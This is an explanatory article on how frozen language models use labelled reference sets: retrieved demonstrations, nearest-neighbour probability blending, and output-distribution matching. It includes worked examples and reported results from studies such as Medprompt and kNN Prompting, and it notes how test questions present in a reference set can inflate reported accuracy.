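# Labelled reference sets for frozen language models, and how they can leak benchmark answers

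## What is a labelled reference set, and how can it adjust a model that stays frozen?

A labelled reference set is a stored collection of questions or other inputs with known correct answers, called labels. An AI system can consult the set when it answers something new. For instance, a company that sorts customer messages might keep a few thousand old ones, each labelled with the team that dealt with it. When a new message arrives, the system finds the most similar old messages and uses their labels to help decide where to send it. This process doesn't change the internal settings of the language model inside the system, so researchers call the model frozen.

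The main attraction of a reference set is that adding an example doesn't require much computing power or access to the model's internals. Retraining a large model requires both, and many companies sell the use of a model without giving that access. However, a reference set makes test scores harder to interpret, because they now reflect the stored answers as well as the model.

### What stays fixed in a frozen model

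A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, give the example of "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write text, the system picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. (Strictly speaking, models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but little here depends on the difference.)

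The prompt is the text that a user or program supplies at the start. If the prompt is a customer message followed by "Team:", the next-word probabilities serve as scores for the teams, say 0.55 for "billing", 0.40 for "delivery" and 0.05 for "account".

The model computes those probabilities with a neural network, which passes lists of numbers through many layers of small computing units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers called weights. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion weights and similar constants. Training sets the weights. The model predicts the next word of some text, and the training program compares the prediction with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more likely.

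Activations are the intermediate results of the model's calculation. They change with the prompt, while the weights stay the same unless somebody trains the model further, so a frozen model can still adapt. Jurafsky and Martin make this point about prompts that contain solved examples, or demonstrations. The demonstrations may improve the model's performance on a new task, but they change only the context and the activations, and the improvement disappears when the conversation ends.

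### Finding the examples that resemble a question

A reference set is only useful if the system can find the relevant part of it, and most systems do this with embeddings. In their Stanford lecture slides *Embeddings*, Boyd and Syed (2025) define an embedding as a function that turns an object, such as a word, document, image or DNA sequence, into a list of numbers. The aim is for two lists to be close together exactly when the two objects are similar. A computer can calculate the distance between lists, but people judge whether objects are similar, so an embedding that suits one purpose may suit another badly. For example, an embedding that groups messages by tone may be bad at grouping them by the team they belong to.

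Embeddings for AI tasks may have a thousand numbers or more. Two are enough to show the arithmetic. Say the new message is "You took my money three weeks ago and nothing has come", and its embedding is (3, 4). One of the stored messages, "I paid for next-day delivery and the box still isn't here", has the embedding (5, 12). The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

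The top part is the dot product, found by multiplying the numbers position by position and adding the results, which gives 3 × 5 + 4 × 12 = 63. The bottom part is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The lengths here are 5 and 13, so the cosine is 63/65, or about 0.97.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, explain that a raw dot product tends to be higher for lists with large numbers. Dividing by the lengths removes this effect, so the result depends only on the direction in which each list points. It ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions, with 0 for unrelated ones. Using only counts of nearby words, Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 between "digital" and "information" and 0.018 between "cherry" and "information".

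The same sum for all five messages in a very small reference set gives this (the messages and numbers are invented):

| Stored message | Label | Embedding | Cosine with the new message |
|---|---|---|---|
| I paid for next-day delivery and the box still isn't here | delivery | (5, 12) | 0.97 |
| When will my refund reach my bank? | billing | (12, 5) | 0.86 |
| My parcel has not arrived | delivery | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
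| You charged me twice this month | billing | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| I can't log in | account | (−4, 3) | 0.00 |

The nearest neighbours are the k stored examples closest to the new message, where the designer chooses k. With k = 3, it has two neighbours labelled "delivery" and one labelled "billing".

### From f(x) to f(x; R)

We write f(x) for the answer a frozen model gives to a question x. If the weights and prompt format are fixed and the system always takes the most probable answer, f(x) depends only on x. For the message about the missing goods, f(x) is "billing", since its probability is 0.55 and the next highest is 0.40. This is the wrong team, because the customer mentions money but is complaining about a delivery.

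With the reference set R, the system's answer becomes f(x; R), which depends on both the question and the set's contents. The system embeds x, finds its nearest neighbours in R, and computes an answer from x, those neighbours and their labels. Two of the three neighbours support "delivery". If the system's designers give those neighbours' labels enough influence, the answer changes from "billing" to "delivery", which is correct.

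Suppose someone then deletes the two delivery messages from the set. The three nearest neighbours are now two billing messages and the one about logging in, so the system answers "billing". The answer has changed even though the model and the question are the same.

The system can use the neighbours' labels in three places. It can put the neighbours and their labels in the prompt, ahead of the new message, as demonstrations. It can calculate a second set of probabilities from the neighbours and blend it with the model's output probabilities. It can also shift the model's activations while the model is running, much as *MIITA* (2026), a method for small language models, does using material retrieved from a memory.

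*Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning* (Rubin, Herzig and Berant, 2021) describes the prompt version in nearly the same terms. For each test input, a retriever selects a small subset from a collection of input-output pairs. A language model with unchanging weights then runs on that subset followed by the input. The retriever was itself a trained model, so a system can contain a frozen language model and still have other parts that are trained.

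### What a reported accuracy is meant to estimate

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare systems. One of the best known, MMLU, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Developers who build a system on labelled data usually divide the data into three parts. They use the training part to set the weights and the validation (or development) part to choose settings such as the number of neighbours. They leave the test part, or test set, alone until the end and report accuracy on it. In BREAK, a dataset that Rubin and colleagues used, the task is to break a complicated question into an ordered list of simple steps. BREAK has about 44,000 training examples, 7,000 for validation and 8,000 for testing.

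Accuracy is the share of test questions that the system gets right. The company's staff have already sorted the test messages by hand, so accuracy on them matters mainly as an estimate of how often the system will be right about next month's messages. Teachers at the University of Washington remind students in lecture slides on text classification that such estimates are noisy. If the test questions are a random sample, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of questions. A system that is right 80% of the time will therefore typically score within a point or two of 80% on a test of 1,000 questions.

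Adding more questions reduces this noise, but it doesn't fix a test set that fails to represent new questions. The test questions must therefore be new to the system.

A frozen model is not being trained, so the training part of a dataset can serve as its reference set instead. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, reviewed 22 papers on looking up demonstrations and found that most work used the full training part this way. Where no such data exist, designers use data from related tasks. One system in the survey translated Chinese questions into database queries with the help of English examples. Other systems had a language model answer the same question several times and kept the most frequent answer as the label. These labels are well-supported guesses, so a set built from them only partly meets the definition's requirement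 of known correct answers.

The validation part of the reference set also supplies information, even when the model's weights don't change. *From Text Decisions to Pixels* (2026), a paper on models that choose between candidate answers about images, treats calibration as a separate intervention. The researchers rescale the model's probabilities by a single number, which they fit on labelled examples set aside for the purpose. This changes neither the model nor its top-ranked answer, but it still requires labelled examples. A reader who knows that a model was frozen therefore knows that its weights didn't change, but not how many correct answers were used elsewhere in the system.

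When a model uses a reference set, accuracy is the share of test questions for which f(x; R) is correct. This figure measures the combination of the model, the reference set and the rule for looking things up in it, not the model alone. Results from Rubin and colleagues show how much the lookup rule can change it. They ran GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, on the validation part of BREAK, and always drew the demonstrations from the same training examples. The model got 1.7% right with demonstrations picked at random, 26.0% with examples that shared words with the question (picked by a standard scoring method called BM25), and 31.9% with examples picked by their trained retriever.

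Researchers can compare methods by keeping everything else the same. *FAAST* (2026), which introduces a way to adapt a model from labelled examples without the usual step-by-step training, leaves all the original weights frozen and gives every method the same examples. A difference in score between two methods then comes from how each uses the examples. The design can't show how the same method would do with other examples, so a company would have to measure that on its own messages.

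### Labelled examples and plain documents

Many systems that look things up use no labels. They search ordinary documents, such as manuals, news articles or web pages, and put the relevant passages in the prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The customer-message system could also search documents, such as the refund policy and the courier's timetable. The model could learn from these that parcels normally take five days, but it would still have to work out which team should get the message. A labelled example gives the model a message of the same form with the team's name attached.

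*kNN-Prompt* (Shi, Michael and colleagues, 2022) shows the difficulty of using a reference set without labels. The researchers used unlabelled text from Wikipedia, news, film reviews and product reviews to adjust the next-word probabilities of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on nine classification tasks. To judge whether a review was favourable, the system compared the probabilities of words like "great" and "terrible". But the passages it retrieved often continued with some other word, such as "cinema", and a given label word appeared among the retrieved next words less than half the time. Average accuracy rose only from 56.2% to 56.6%. It reached 69.6% after the researchers let related words count towards each label (so that "silly" counted as "terrible") and corrected for words that the model tended to favour regardless of the input.

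Plain text can still help a lot if it is close to the task. On customer reviews, Shi and colleagues got better results with 6 million tokens of Amazon reviews than with their whole mixed store of 465 million tokens.

A single system can use both kinds of store. Luo and colleagues describe a framework that retrieves background knowledge in one step and similar solved examples in another. The difference between the two kinds depends more on content than on file format. For example, a help page that lists old messages along with the team that handled each one is a labelled reference set, even if its owner calls it something else.

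If a test question is also in the reference set, the system can find it there with a cosine similarity of 1 and copy its label. This lookup then counts as a correct answer, so the reported accuracy overstates how well the system will do on questions that aren't in the set.

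## How do retrieved examples in the prompt change the answer?

The simplest way to use a reference set is to copy its relevant parts into the prompt. The model then continues a text that already contains several solved examples, and its probabilities shift towards answers that fit the pattern. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

### From stored examples to an answer

Before any question arrives, the system runs every stored message through an embedding model once and saves the results. When the message about the missing goods comes in, the system embeds it with the same model and finds its three nearest neighbours, which are the two delivery messages and the one asking about a refund.

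A short program then writes the prompt. It might begin with "Message: When will my refund reach my bank? Team: billing", continue with the two delivery messages in the same format, and end with the new message and the word "Team:". Without examples, the model gave "billing" 0.55 and "delivery" 0.40. With the three examples, it might give "delivery" 0.70 and "billing" 0.28 (these numbers are also invented), so the system sends the message to the delivery team.

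An answer can also be longer than one word. If C is the text of the neighbours with their labels, x is the question and the answer y has T tokens, then

p(y | C, x) = p(y₁ | C, x) × p(y₂ | C, x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | C, x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The model generates each word of its answer based on the whole prompt, including the retrieved examples, so the examples can affect every word as well as the answer's format and length. If three examples each end in a team's name, the model is unlikely to answer with a paragraph.

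The designer still has to choose the embedding model, the similarity measure, the number of neighbours and their order. Some of these choices matter far more than others.

### Close examples and random ones

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, its researchers picked examples for the prompt at random from each task's training data. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, showed that accuracy depended on which examples were picked. On a test of whether film reviews were favourable, five random selections gave accuracies of 94.6%, 95.0%, 95.8%, 93.9% and 86.9%. On 100 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, GPT-3 got 46% right when the prompt contained the ten training questions closest to the test question, and 31% when it contained the ten farthest.

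The full experiments compared random demonstrations with nearest neighbours. They also tested the neighbours without GPT-3, by taking a vote among their labels or copying the closest one's answer. The figures below all use RoBERTa, a general-purpose embedding model. The last row is a BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with a human-written one.

| Task | Random examples in the prompt | Neighbours' answers without GPT-3 | Nearest neighbours in the prompt |
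|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 88.0 | 50.2 | 92.0 |
| Natural Questions | 28.6 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| WebQuestions | 41.0 | 23.9 | 47.7 |
| TriviaQA | 59.2 | 26.2 | 57.5 |
| Describing a table in words (ToTTo) | 28.4 | 14.1 | 40.3 |

On four of the five tasks, GPT-3 with close examples beat both GPT-3 with random examples and the neighbours alone. On TriviaQA, close examples were slightly worse than random ones until Liu and colleagues switched to an embedding model with extra training in judging whether sentences mean the same thing, which raised the score to 62.4. The same switch lowered accuracy on film reviews from 92.0% to 90.2%, while an embedding model trained on film reviews raised it to 93.4%. With that last model, however, a vote among the neighbours alone got 92.5%, so the language model may add less when the embeddings suit the task better.

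The number of neighbours depended partly on space, because GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. The researchers fitted in 64 short questions from Natural Questions, but only ten from TriviaQA and two tables. For film reviews, they stopped at three because more didn't help. On Natural Questions, scores rose as the number of examples increased from 5 to 64, and neighbours beat random examples throughout.

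The order of the retrieved examples made little difference. On Natural Questions, putting the closest example first gave 41.6%, and putting it last, right before the question, gave 42.8%. Closest-first was slightly better on the other two question sets. The experiments don't show which similarity measure is best, because they used straight-line distance with one embedding model and cosine similarity with the others.

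Scores on Natural Questions rose considerably as the researchers enlarged the reference set from 1,000 examples to 70,000, while scores with random examples barely moved. A larger set is more likely to contain a question similar to the new one, sometimes nearly identical. One test question asked which garden the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, in Delhi, were modelled on. The retrieved examples included almost the same question, with the answer "The Persian style of architecture". GPT-3 answered correctly, whereas with random examples it had named the wrong garden. Part of the 13-point gain on this dataset therefore came from finding facts in the prompt rather than from learning how to do the task.

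### Training the retriever

A useful demonstration may need to resemble the question in something other than its meaning, such as the steps of its solution. In BREAK, a dataset where a model must split a question into steps, one test question is "Give the code of the airport with the least flights". One retriever, trained to look for solutions that share words, picked a question about the destination with the fewest flights. The retriever that Rubin and colleagues built picked "What is the code of the city with the most students?" That question isn't about airports, but its solution has the same steps, ending with the code. The model solved the test question with the second retriever's examples but failed with the first's.

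To build their retriever, Rubin and colleagues used a language model to judge which examples were helpful. For each training question x with correct output y, they first found 50 other examples with similar outputs, using word matching. They put each candidate e in the prompt on its own and had GPT-Neo, the scoring model, calculate

s(e) = p(y | e, x)

A scoring model rated each candidate example by the probability it assigned to the correct output after reading the candidate and the question. A candidate that yields a probability of 0.30 is a much better demonstration than one that yields 0.02. The five highest-scoring candidates served as good examples and the five lowest-scoring as bad ones. Two small embedding networks, one for questions and one for examples, were then trained to give good pairs a high dot product and bad pairs a low one. The weights of the scoring model and the answering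 model never changed.

The scoring model requires the correct output, which is available only for training questions, so it is not used at test time. Instead, the system embeds the new question, finds the examples whose embeddings have the highest dot products with it, and puts as many as will fit into the prompt, with the best match last.

Besides the gain on BREAK, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 64.2% on MTOP, which turns spoken-style commands into formal queries, and from 51.4% to 54.3% on SMCalFlow, a similar dataset about calendars and other everyday tasks. These gains are over the best competing retriever. BM25, a word-matching method, also beat a general-purpose embedding model on all three datasets by between 2 and 5 points, so embeddings aren't necessarily the better choice for tasks like these.

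The model that scores examples to train the retriever can be different from the model that answers the questions. With a retriever trained on GPT-Neo's probabilities, the much larger GPT-3 got 62.6% on a sample of MTOP questions, compared with 52.5% when the examples were chosen by word matching and 7.6% when they were random. A company that can't afford to run a large paid model on millions of candidate pairs can therefore use a smaller model to score them.

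When Rubin and colleagues let the scoring model see the correct test output when choosing examples, accuracy on BREAK reached 43.1%, compared with 31.9% for the retriever. No real system could do this, but it shows that better examples were available. On MTOP, 71.6% of the model's outputs that reused a demonstration's structure were correct, compared with 23.4% of those that didn't, though questions with a close match in the prompt may also be easier.

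### Medprompt

The best-known system of this kind is Medprompt, which researchers at Microsoft built for GPT-4. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested it on nine sets of medical questions. The main one was MedQA, with 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

Medprompt first prepares its reference set from the training questions. It embeds each question and has GPT-4 write out its reasoning and choose an answer. The system stores the question and reasoning only if the answer matches the label, since a wrong answer probably means the reasoning contains a mistake. This filter misses some errors because flawed reasoning can still lead to the right option.

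For each test question, the system finds the five nearest stored questions by cosine similarity and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning and answers. GPT-4 then reasons about the new question in the same way. The system repeats this five times and takes the most common answer. It shuffles the answer options each time because GPT-4 tended to favour certain positions in the list, whatever the options were.

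GPT-4 had scored 81.4% on MedQA with five ordinary examples. Medprompt raised this to 90.2%, which also beat the best medically tuned model of the time, and it improved scores on all nine datasets. The researchers measured each component's contribution by adding them one at a time. Written reasoning added 3.4 points, while examples in the prompt and voting over shuffled options added 2.2 points each. The researchers warned that these figures depend on the order in which the components were added.

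Retrieval seems to have contributed fairly little to the score. With the same five examples for every question, reasoning written by GPT-4 and no voting, the score was 86.9%. Voting accounts for about 2.2 of the further 3.3 points gained, which leaves roughly one point for retrieving similar examples. The standard error on a test of this size is about 0.8 points, so a one-point gain is weak evidence that retrieval helped. GPT-4's reasoning also worked better than clinicians' reasoning, which scored 83.8% in the same set-up.

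Trying one idea after another could have tuned the prompt to the test questions, so Nori and colleagues set aside a random 20% of each dataset and didn't look at it until the design was final. Average accuracy was 91.3% on the questions they had set aside and 90.6% on the rest, so such overfitting was probably not a problem. But the check can't reveal test questions that were also in the reference set, because these would raise both scores about equally.

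A year later, many of the same researchers ran similar tests on o1-preview, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) found that it scored 96.0% on MedQA without examples and significantly lower with five. Across all their benchmarks, adding examples had mixed effects and lowered scores slightly on average, while voting over several runs helped every time. They suggested that similar examples may have confused the model.

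This result comes from one early reasoning model tested on exam questions. It already knew most of the answers, so it had little to gain from seeing more questions of the same type. The company's messages are different because reasoning can't reveal which team handles complaints about late refunds. The model has to get that from the company's own examples, if it uses their labels at all.

### Do the labels in the prompt matter?

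Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that whether the labels were correct hardly mattered. They put 16 randomly chosen training examples in the prompt and replaced the correct labels with random ones, testing six models on up to 26 datasets with two ways of calculating the answer. Scores usually fell by no more than 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

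Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when answers were calculated in the usual way. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing the format, the kind of text to expect and the range of possible answers. On this view, a model can already recognise a favourable review, and the examples show that the answer should be "positive" or "negative".

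Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disagreed. They repeated the experiment with newer models and varied the number of examples from none to as many as would fit. They also measured how much probability the model gave to the correct label, as well as whether that label came first. For the largest model, Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, random labels lowered the average log probability of the correct answer on film reviews by 0.51, so its typical probability fell to e^(−0.51), or about 60%, of what it had been. With only two possible labels, such a drop from 0.95 to 0.57 wouldn't change the answer, so accuracy can fail to show a large effect.

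Kossen and colleagues gave three other reasons for the different results. Random labels do more harm as the number of examples grows, and Min and colleagues mostly used 16 or fewer. Larger models are also more sensitive to random labels, and GPT-3 was the only model in the earlier study with more than 20 billion weights. Some of the earlier scores may also have been close to chance, so random labels could not lower them much.

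The most convincing evidence comes from a task that no model could have seen in training. Kossen and colleagues took private messages between two of them and asked Llama 2 models to say who wrote each one. Accuracy was well above chance and rose with more examples, so the models must have learned from the labels. But when the researchers changed the labels to contradict what a model had learned in training, its performance improved for a while and then levelled off. A company that used "billing" to mean deliveries might therefore never get a model to follow its convention fully.

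*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested what happens when all the example labels are the same. In the main task, models saw eight labelled examples and then decided whether a description fitted a dog or a cat. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", six models with up to 8 billion weights got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right. With four examples of each animal, they got between 51% and 86% right. These figures cover only the dog descriptions. With all-"cat" labels, accuracy on an even mix of dogs and cats would be closer to half, because a model that always answers "cat" gets every cat right.

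Nonsense labels had a similar effect. When the examples had labels such as "foo" and "vex", the models gave these words 42% to 67% of the total probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. The models seem to have treated the labels in the prompt as the list of permitted answers, much as Min and colleagues had suggested. One model with 8 billion weights had an accuracy of 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and zero when all eight were.

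These results matter for retrieval because neighbours often share a label. This usually helps, because a message whose neighbours all went to the delivery team probably belongs there too. It becomes a problem when the neighbours all have the wrong label. For example, if the system retrieved only billing messages for the customer whose goods never arrived, "delivery" wouldn't appear as a possible answer in the prompt. Min and colleagues' result doesn't rule out this problem, because they chose their examples at random and so mostly had a mixture of labels.

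Liu proposes adding one correctly labelled example of another class at the end of the prompt. In the dog test, this raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, but the same example had no effect when it came first. Order can matter a lot when the labels are lopsided, though it hardly mattered in the 2021 experiments with GPT-3. Most of Liu's models were not trained as assistants. In one that was, the usual chat format reduced the gap between uniform and mixed labels to 18 points, so the problem may be milder in the models that most people use, but they still need to be tested for it.

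### Stores of solved tasks and written lessons

A message and a team's name make a short example, but many current systems are agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as web search. An agent could infer little about how to do its next task from the final answer to an old one. Since 2025, a common solution has been to store whole solved tasks, or advice that a model wrote after attempting tasks with known answers.

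Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, stored past tasks. Each entry, or case, records the situation, what the agent did and whether it worked, so failures stay in the store as warnings. One frozen model (GPT-4.1) makes the plans and another carries them out. For a new situation s, the system picks a case c from its store M and puts it in the prompt. The probability that the agent takes action a is

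π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c)

The sum runs over all the cases. The term μ(c | s, M) is the probability of picking case c, and p(a | s, c) is the probability that the frozen model takes action a after reading it. Suppose there are two cases. The system picks the first with probability 0.73, and the model takes the right action after reading it with probability 0.8. The system picks the second with probability 0.27, and the model takes the right action after reading it with probability 0.4. The chance of the right action is 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.4, or about 0.69. The model's weights are fixed, so the system can improve only by storing better cases or picking better ones.

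Memento learns from results which cases to pick. Each case has a score Q, which estimates how well the agent will do if it uses that case in a situation like the current one. The system picks cases with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where the setting α controls how often it tries lower-scoring cases. With scores of 1 and 0 and α = 1, this gives the 0.73 and 0.27 in the example. Rubin and colleagues trained their retriever on the probability of a known correct output. Memento's selector instead learns from whether the agent succeeded, which suits tasks with many acceptable solutions.

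Zhou and colleagues reported that the stored cases added 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points on tasks unlike those the agent had practised on. The whole system scored 79.4% on the test set of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools. The store grows as the agent works, so the score also depends on which tasks the agent has already seen.

Cai, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, stored written lessons instead. Ordinary Group Relative Policy Optimization compares a model's attempts at the same problem and adjusts its weights to favour the better ones. The training-free version keeps the comparison but leaves the weights unchanged. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a large open model, make five attempts at each of 100 maths problems with known answers. When some attempts were right and others wrong, the model summarised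 them, explained the difference and wrote a short lesson. It could then add the lesson to a list, or use it to revise or delete an earlier one. After three passes through the problems, the whole list went into the prompt for every new question, with no search for the most relevant lessons.

The lessons were tested on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American maths competition, with results averaged over 32 runs per problem. The model could also run code.

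| What the prompt contained | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 80.0% | 67.9% |
| Lessons the model wrote without practising | 79.8% | 67.3% |
| Lessons from practice without the known answers | 80.7% | 68.9% |
| Lessons from practice with the known answers | 82.7% | 73.3% |

General advice from the model didn't help, and practice without the answers helped only a little. The labels accounted for 2.0 of the 2.7 points gained on AIME 2024 and 4.4 of the 5.4 points gained on AIME 2025. The correct answers to 100 problems had improved scores on other problems, even though the lessons were meant to hold general advice. The process cost about $18. However, each edition of AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 5.4 points is fewer than two problems. Running each problem 32 times reduces the noise from the model's random choices but doesn't enlarge the sample of problems.

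How much written lessons help also depends on the model that reads them. *Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that rules help only as far as a model can read and apply them, and that they may no longer suit a model after its weights change. Cai and colleagues saw a possible sign of this dependence in a web search test. With lessons, DeepSeek's score rose from 66.7% to 68.6%, while a smaller model, QwQ-32B, fell from 27.5% to 25.5%. They suggested that the method needs a capable model, but the test used only 51 questions, so each change amounts to a single question. On the full benchmark, which they ran only with DeepSeek, lessons raised the score from 63.2% to 67.8%.

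## How can neighbours' labels be mixed into the output probabilities?

Examples and lessons in the prompt only help if the model uses them well. To avoid depending on this, a system can leave the prompt unchanged, calculate a second set of probabilities from the neighbours' labels, and take a weighted average of that set and the model's own. This uses no space in the prompt, but the system needs access to the model's output probabilities and, in the original version, its activations.

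### The nearest-neighbour language model

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, used this method to predict the next word of ordinary text. They ran a frozen model once over 103 million words of Wikipedia. At each position they stored 1,024 activations from near the end of the model as an embedding of the text so far, and labelled it with the word that came next.

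To continue a new text x, the system runs the model on x, takes the same activations, and finds the k stored pairs with the closest embeddings. If neighbour i lies at distance dᵢ and has the label yᵢ, the neighbours give the answer y the probability

p_neighbours(y | x) = [sum of exp(−dᵢ) over neighbours with yᵢ = y] / [sum of exp(−dᵢ) over all neighbours]

Each extra unit of distance divides a neighbour's weight by about 2.7. An answer that none of the neighbours has as its label gets a probability of zero. The system then blends this with the model's own output:

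p(y | x) = λ × p_neighbours(y | x) + (1 − λ) × p_model(y | x)

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1, and designers usually choose it by trying several values on validation data. The same formulas work for a labelled reference set. To build one, the company from the earlier examples would run the model on each old message followed by "Team:" and store the activations with the team's name.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the model gives A 0.60 and B 0.40. The system finds three neighbours:

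| Neighbour's label | Distance | Weight, exp(−distance) | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.368 | 0.422 |
| B | 1 | 0.368 | 0.422 |
| A | 2 | 0.135 | 0.155 |

The neighbours therefore give B about 0.845 and A about 0.155. With λ = 0.5, the blended probabilities are

p(B) = 0.5 × 0.845 + 0.5 × 0.40 ≈ 0.62

p(A) = 0.5 × 0.155 + 0.5 × 0.60 ≈ 0.38

The answer changes from A to B. With λ = 0.2, B would get only 0.49 and the answer would stay A. The change happens once λ passes about 0.22.

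The formula also prevents the neighbours from changing any answer's probability by more than λ. If λ is 0.25 and every neighbour is labelled B, the model must already give B more than a third of the probability for B to win. This limit protects the model's confident answers even when they are wrong.

Later versions divide each distance by a number called the temperature before calculating the weights. A high temperature makes distance matter less. At a temperature of 10, B's share in the example falls from 0.845 to 0.69, close to the two thirds it would get from a simple count of labels.

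Khandelwal and colleagues measured success by perplexity, the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word that came next. A perplexity of 16 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 16 equally likely words, so lower is better. With 1,024 neighbours and λ = 0.25, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the store held only the text the model had been trained on.

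The gains were larger when the store held text that the model had not been trained on. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books, and adding a store of book text lowered it to 20.47. The best λ for this task was 0.65, since the model's own predictions were less useful. In another test, a model trained on 100 million words had a perplexity of 13.73 with a store of 3 billion words. The same type of model trained on all 3 billion words, without a store, had a higher perplexity of 15.17.

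Khandelwal and colleagues found that the cases where the neighbours did much better than the model typically involved names, facts or near-duplicates of stored sentences. In a passage about Anzac Day, the correct next word was "honour". The model gave it a probability of 0.025, while the neighbours gave it 0.995 because the store held almost the same passage.

### Why label words need synonyms

Neighbours from ordinary text are often followed by words that aren't among the labels, so the plain formula barely helped Shi and colleagues before they developed kNN-Prompt.

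To solve this, they widened each label to a group of words. They added the five words with the most similar embeddings, plus any synonyms in ConceptNet, a public database of how words relate. "Great" then included "good" and "perfect", and "terrible" included "awful" and "poor". With these groups, a label got some probability from the neighbours 78% of the time, up from about 45%.

Some label words are probable whatever the input. To correct for this, the system divides each label word's probability after the whole prompt by its probability after a short stock phrase, such as "It was". For example, if "great" has a probability of 0.020 after a review and 0.010 after the stock phrase, its ratio is 2. If "terrible" has probabilities of 0.015 and 0.003, its ratio is 5, so the system chooses "terrible" even though "great" was more probable after the review.

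The synonyms and the correction account for 10.9 points of kNN-Prompt's 13.4-point average gain on nine tasks. They reached 67.1% accuracy without any lookup, and adding the neighbours contributed the other 2.5 points. When Shi and colleagues used the correction without synonyms, adding the neighbours lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 64.2%.

*Memory Decoder* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on these nine tasks. With the same correction, average accuracy was 67.24% for the plain formula and 67.45% for the model alone.

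A labelled reference set mostly avoids the problem. Every stored message is followed by a team's name, so all of the neighbours' probability goes to possible answers.

### Matching whole output distributions

*kNN Prompting* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used labelled examples and dropped the weighted average. For each stored example that isn't a demonstration, the system runs the frozen model on a prompt containing a few fixed demonstrations and the example without its label. It then stores the model's whole output distribution, which gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary, with the example's correct label.

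The system runs a test question through the model in the same way, then looks for the stored distributions that are most like the new one. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a test distribution p and a stored distribution q, it is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) × ln[p(v) / q(v)]

where the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The three closest examples then vote on the answer.

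A two-word vocabulary is enough to show why this can work better than asking the model directly. Suppose a model leans towards "billing" for every message, and a new message gives "billing" 0.60 and "delivery" 0.40. One stored message gave 0.55 and 0.45, and its correct label is "delivery". Another gave 0.90 and 0.10, and its correct label is "billing". The divergences are

0.60 × ln(0.60/0.55) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.45) ≈ 0.005

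0.60 × ln(0.60/0.90) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.10) ≈ 0.311

The new message is much closer to the delivery message, so with one neighbour the system answers "delivery". The model's top answer was "billing" for all three messages, but it gave "billing" a lower probability for the delivery messages, and the system can use that difference. Xu and colleagues explain their results by saying that a model's output may describe a question well even when it is a poor answer, and that the stored labels are correct even where the model was wrong.

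They tested the method on ten classification tasks, including film reviews, news topics and question types. The figures below are average accuracies for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) and Meta's open model OPT (30 billion weights).

| Labelled examples per class | GPT-2 XL | OPT 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with as many examples as fit | 68.3% | 80.2% |
| 32 | 77.0% | 83.6% |
| 64 | 78.9% | 85.1% |
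| 128 | 80.1% | 85.4% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 85.8% |
| 512 | 81.9% | 86.0% |
| 1,024 | 82.0% | 86.0% |

Most of the gain came from the first 32 examples per class, and going from 512 to 1,024 added almost nothing. At 1,024 per class, a task with two labels needs 2,048 examples, and tasks with more labels need more.

Xu and colleagues also tried putting the most similar examples in the prompt. With 1,024 examples per class to choose from, GPT-2 XL averaged about 73% that way, 9 points below kNN Prompting. However, GPT-2 XL's context window holds only 1,024 tokens, which for some tasks left room for just one or two examples per class. The gap may be much smaller for models with far longer context windows.

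The method needs the probabilities of all words, including those that aren't labels. When Xu and colleagues kept only the label words, GPT-2 XL's average fell from 82.0% to 76.8%. A company that pays for access to a model might not be able to use the method fully if the service returns probabilities for only the few most probable words.

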